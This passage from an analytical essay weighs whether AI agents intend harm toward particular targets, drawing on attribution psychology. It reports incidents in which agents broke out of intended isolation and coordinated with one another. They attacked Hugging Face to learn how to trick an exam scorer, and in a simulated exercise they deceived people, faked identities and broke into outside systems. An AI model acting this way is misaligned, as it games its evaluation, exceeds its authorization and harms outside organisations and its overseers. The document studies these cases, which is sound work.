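Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on AI models to search the records and classify the answers. It has published the transcript of the PyPI incident so that others can build on its analysis. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, but doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is also separate from the investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

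### Running the exercise again

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. The company counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

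The newer models did severe harm only when they said that the environment was simulated. In 24% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people or organisations it was dealing with were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while saying that both were real. All three models were right that they were in a simulation, so we can't tell from these runs how they would treat a real company. Anthropic also didn't test whether a model would keep the same outsider as its target once a different one became more useful. Its figures therefore measure how willing the models were to attack someone, not whether they were targeting anyone in particular.

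### Hugging Face and the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and many of them knew that the company had nothing to do with their assigned tasks. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must get a flag by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. Many of the exercises were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these joined the attack.

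The agents had already found another way to work out the flags. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and believed the scorer, which decides whether an agent has passed, would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped records of other runs on Hugging Face would help them understand and trick the scorer. In METR's August report on the incident, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how to trick the scorer, not to steal answers.

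They had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many agents had more than one.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
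| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records of other runs for about 30. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, but none of the reasons is about Hugging Face itself. The agents still intended to break into Hugging Face, just as the man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption intended to corrupt the mayor. They also knew which company they were attacking. One of them reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." So if these agents had intentions, they probably had de re intentions about Hugging Face, but only as a means.

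Some agents thought that the scorer, or the programs they had to attack, might be hosted at Hugging Face. One of the coordinating agents asked the agents under it to look for a connection, though it noted that there probably wasn't one. They found none, and the coordinating agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if it cared about Hugging Face only as a possible way to reach something else. But the record of its run ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

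The agents were trying to get around a check on how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI's scorer didn't check that. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had already worked out. They harmed a real company because of something that didn't exist, as Mythos 5 did with its fictional company.

Many of the agents may have had no reason of their own to choose Hugging Face. Of 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, over 90% soon joined in, often with little idea of how it would help them. Some may have been aiming only at whatever the group was attacking at the time. The group had broken into another outside system before attacking Hugging Face, and on 13 July the remaining agents went back to attacking OpenAI's own software.

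Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the researchers found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They also couldn't question the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. With access, they could have told a copy of an attacking agent how the scorer worked and seen whether it still attacked Hugging Face. Defense One (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that investigators have "only scratched the surface of what these agents did and why".

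Anthropic's simplified simulation of the attack provides some independent evidence that the motive was to score well. None of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored did so in 38% of runs. The only way to reach the flag in the simulation was through Hugging Face, so we don't know whether this version would have attacked another company just as readily.

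## How people attribute intentions to machines

Most people who decide that an agent meant to hurt somebody rely on a headline or a blog post and have not read the agent's transcripts. The commenters who sided with MJ Rathbun against Shambaugh did the same. Psychologists were studying how easily people make such judgements long before AI agents existed.

### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed women students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a door. The filmmakers animated the shapes by moving cardboard pieces a short distance between exposures.

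Heider and Simmel asked a first group of 34 students to write down what happened in a short film of moving geometric shapes. One student described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, usually people, though two saw birds. In one typical account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

A second group, of 36 students, was told to treat the shapes as people. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". They agreed less about why it attacked the small triangle. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman, 11 thought the large triangle was simply a bully, and one saw an angry mother punishing her two children for coming home late.

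These stories imply different targets. A bully who picks on smaller people would have hit any small shape, whereas the mother is angry with those two children and would leave a neighbour's children alone. The film has only one small triangle, so nothing in it could favour either story. The experiment is strong evidence that people readily see an attack, but it doesn't show that they can tell whom an attack is aimed at.

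In a later experiment, participants steered a shape called the sheep around a screen full of moving darts. The darts moved the same way everywhere, but in some regions they pointed at the sheep and in others they were turned side-on to it. According to Yale Scientific, people told to avoid all the darts spent significantly less time in the regions where the darts pointed at them. So people can feel hunted by things that aren't following them. An agent that puts Ana's name in every message to her may give her a similar impression, even if it addresses every editor by name.

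### Robots and chatbots

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviews 155 empirical studies. People tend to attribute mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and more readily to humans than to robots, though this seems to depend on how sociably the machine behaves. Attribution also depends on the person's age and motivation, and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity.

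The review also found that people's self-reports can conflict with their behaviour or brain activity. Someone might deny on a questionnaire that a robot wants anything and still step out of its way as if it did. The questionnaires are also hard to compare. Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed 501 papers in search of good questionnaires about the minds of humanoid robots, included only 11, and found no standard instrument.

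Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* that researchers have paid little attention to what people think a robot believes about them. This gap matters because a victim who says "it knew it was me" is claiming that the machine had such a belief.

People also attribute mental states to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in which most of a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users attributed more. But experience is different from intention, and someone could attribute either one to a chatbot without the other.

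### Who gets the blame

The evidence is mixed on whether people blame machines more than humans, as Carro and Lagnado (2026) explain in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In 2015, Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a robot more than a human for not making the utilitarian choice, the one with the best overall consequences, in a moral dilemma. In 2021, Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision in a story about farming. In a 2025 study on self-driving cars, people blamed the system more than the human, but in another 2025 study, on healthcare, they judged the two about equally.

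A difference in blame isn't enough to show that people see different intentions. People might blame a robot less because they think it meant no harm, or because they think blaming a robot is pointless.

The AI systems in Carro and Lagnado's five experiments are the closest to the agents this report covers. Participants from the UK and the US read a story in which a user and an AI system contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated both the user and the AI on scales from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, 52 to 56 people read each version of the story. The table shows the average blame ratings.

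| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides for itself both to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 |

People shifted most of the blame to the AI once it chose the means. Giving it its own goal, a desire for power, made almost no further difference. This resembles the legal rule that people directly intend the means they choose as well as their ends.

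In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI. When an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack accounts, people gave the human an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. When one told the other to do the hacking, people blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as having little freedom to refuse.

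Another experiment divided the AI into a language model, which worked out the steps, and a tool, which carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool a blame rating of 79 and the model 70. These ratings seem to depend partly on which component carried out the theft, since participants looking only for intent would be expected to blame the model more for making the plan.

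Participants didn't rate intention, but in the first experiment about a quarter of their written explanations referred to intent or to foreseeing the harm. Carro and Lagnado think people favour whoever acted knowingly and on purpose, and their results mostly fit this view. But they admit that they assumed the hacker's intention, and that a real AI might, for example, be aware that somebody was testing it.

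### A victim with a name

The victims in these stories are the unnamed owners of the hacked accounts. Carro and Lagnado did not compare a story about a particular victim with a story about an arbitrary one. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on language-model agents that varies whether there is a specific victim, whether the agent harmed the right person, or whether it knew who the person was.

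Such an experiment would need only a few versions of the newsletter story. In one, the agent upsets Ana because she is the editor. In another, it keeps writing to her after Ben has taken over. In a third, it writes to a different Ana Ruiz by mistake. In a fourth, it upsets Ana through an anonymous complaint without knowing that she wrote the complaint. Other participants would read the same stories about a human assistant.

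The wording of the questions would matter because "Did the agent mean to upset Ana?" is ambiguous. Someone who thinks the agent meant to upset the editor could reasonably say yes. It would be better to also ask, "Would it have written to Ben if he had been the editor?" If people judge as courts usually do, they will blame the agent about as much for upsetting the wrong Ana as for upsetting the right one, but still recognise that it made a mistake.

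### What the answers are evidence of

Interpretationists hold that a system has intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Even if 90% of participants said the agent meant to upset Ana, their agreement wouldn't show that this intention explains its behaviour well. Carro and Lagnado's participants never had to predict what the AI would do next, so they might all have agreed on a bad explanation.

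Heider and Simmel's third experiment shows that agreement among viewers can prove little about intentions. They played the film backwards to 44 students, and all but two still saw human actions. In one story the large triangle was a prisoner whom the others came to kill. If such reports proved intentions, the cardboard would have had different purposes depending on which way the film was played. An interpretationist can reply that the backward stories varied much more than the forward ones, which suggests that they explained the movements less well. An interpretationist can also reply that no story about the triangle would help anyone predict where the cardboard would go the next day.

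On an interpretationist view, the question is whether people who attribute an intention to an agent predict its behavior better than people who don't. Researchers could test this with an agent that emails Ana, an editor whose job later goes to Ben. They could show participants the agent's first emails to Ana, ask whom it was trying to reach, and then ask whom it would write to after Ben took over. If participants who answered "Ana herself" predicted this more accurately than those who answered "the editor", and more accurately than a simple rule such as "it replies to the newest message", their success would be evidence that the agent's intention was directed at Ana.

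If an intention is an internal state, even these predictions would be only indirect evidence of one. The existing studies would then mostly measure people, whose judgments of robots can differ for reasons unrelated to the robots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes research by Spatola and colleagues in which participants judged scenes of humans with robots. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs were more likely to attribute thought to the robots, but no more likely to attribute emotion. Among Western participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs were more likely to attribute emotion, but no more likely to attribute thought.

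It is also often unclear what people mean when they say a machine wanted something. Datteri (2025) points out in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that people can attribute beliefs and desires to a robot without thinking that it really has them. Few studies have asked people whether they think it does. Two people could attribute the same intention to a robot and make the same predictions, even though one means it literally and the other as shorthand. Asking them would clarify what they believe, but not whether the robot has the intention.

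### Agency as a social judgement

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that an individual's agency depends on how others treat it. What matters most is whether they hold it accountable by praising or blaming it, asking it for reasons, and recognising its rights and duties. The paper therefore rejects the idea that agency is a property an individual has in some quantity, or a hidden fact about the machine to discover. It cites an experiment in which some people who talked to a chatbot saw it as an agent and others didn't. Its own test is whether you would give an AI agent a present and expect one in return.

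They also criticise researchers who study deception in language models. If a prompt tells a model that it wants to achieve something by deceiving people, the researchers have treated it as an agent before the experiment starts, so it isn't surprising that they find an agent. This objection is fair for some experiments, but it applies less well to the blackmail tests, where some models behaved harmfully even when the company's plans didn't conflict with the goal in their instructions.

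Their view fits practices that depend on a social decision. California, for instance, has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate. There is little point in asking whether the agent owes Ana an apology if nobody would ever treat its apology as settling anything.

The best reply to the view that intentions depend on attribution is that people can have intentions nobody attributes to them. A woman who secretly plans to poison Ana intends to do it before anyone suspects her. Timaite and Castelle could answer that she, unlike an AI agent, already lives among people who hold one another accountable. That explains why she would be answerable for the plan but not why the plan is about Ana. Suppose Ana's colleagues blame the agent, while its user calls it a tool. Whether the agent will switch its efforts from Ana to Ben when he becomes editor still depends on the agent and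 its instructions, and either side could be wrong about it.

Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies may describe their products as agents to avoid blame. Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would work. When they added a developer who had skipped the safety tests or ignored the results, participants rated the developer as a major cause. Their ratings of the user fell, but those of the AI hardly changed. But Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Joo in which seeing a mind in an AI led people to blame it more and hold the human less accountable.

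### Seeing a mind that isn't there

Another argument is that people are too quick to see intentions, so their impressions of an agent are weak evidence that it has them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* collects several reasons for this view. According to the psychologist Justin Barrett, evolution made humans oversensitive to signs of agency, because mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is much less dangerous than missing a real one. Fluent text adds to this tendency by seeming to come from a person, since for most of history only people could hold a conversation. The paper calls this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and notes that it may happen even when people know they are talking to a computer.

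The early chatbot ELIZA is the usual warning against attributing mental states to machines, because its users credited it with understanding and empathy on the basis of superficial cues. Cappelen and Dever reply that the illusion wears off quickly with ELIZA, whereas current models still seem to be language users after long conversations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* answers that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on, and that a machine that kept up the impression perfectly might just be a better ELIZA.

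That answer is right that a lasting impression isn't proof. But if better performance could never count in favour of an attribution, the argument would no longer depend on evidence about the machine. An oversensitive alarm is also right sometimes, when there is a predator in the bush. The paper accepts that some psychological attributions to AI systems may be correct.

Showing that someone has wrongly attributed an intention requires knowledge of the system as well as the observer. This is easy with the triangles, because Heider and Simmel moved them. With an AI agent, it takes experiments like Anthropic's reruns of Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company. Someone who read only the headline might have thought the model was hostile to the company. The reruns are evidence against that, but not against the weaker claim that the model intended to break in.
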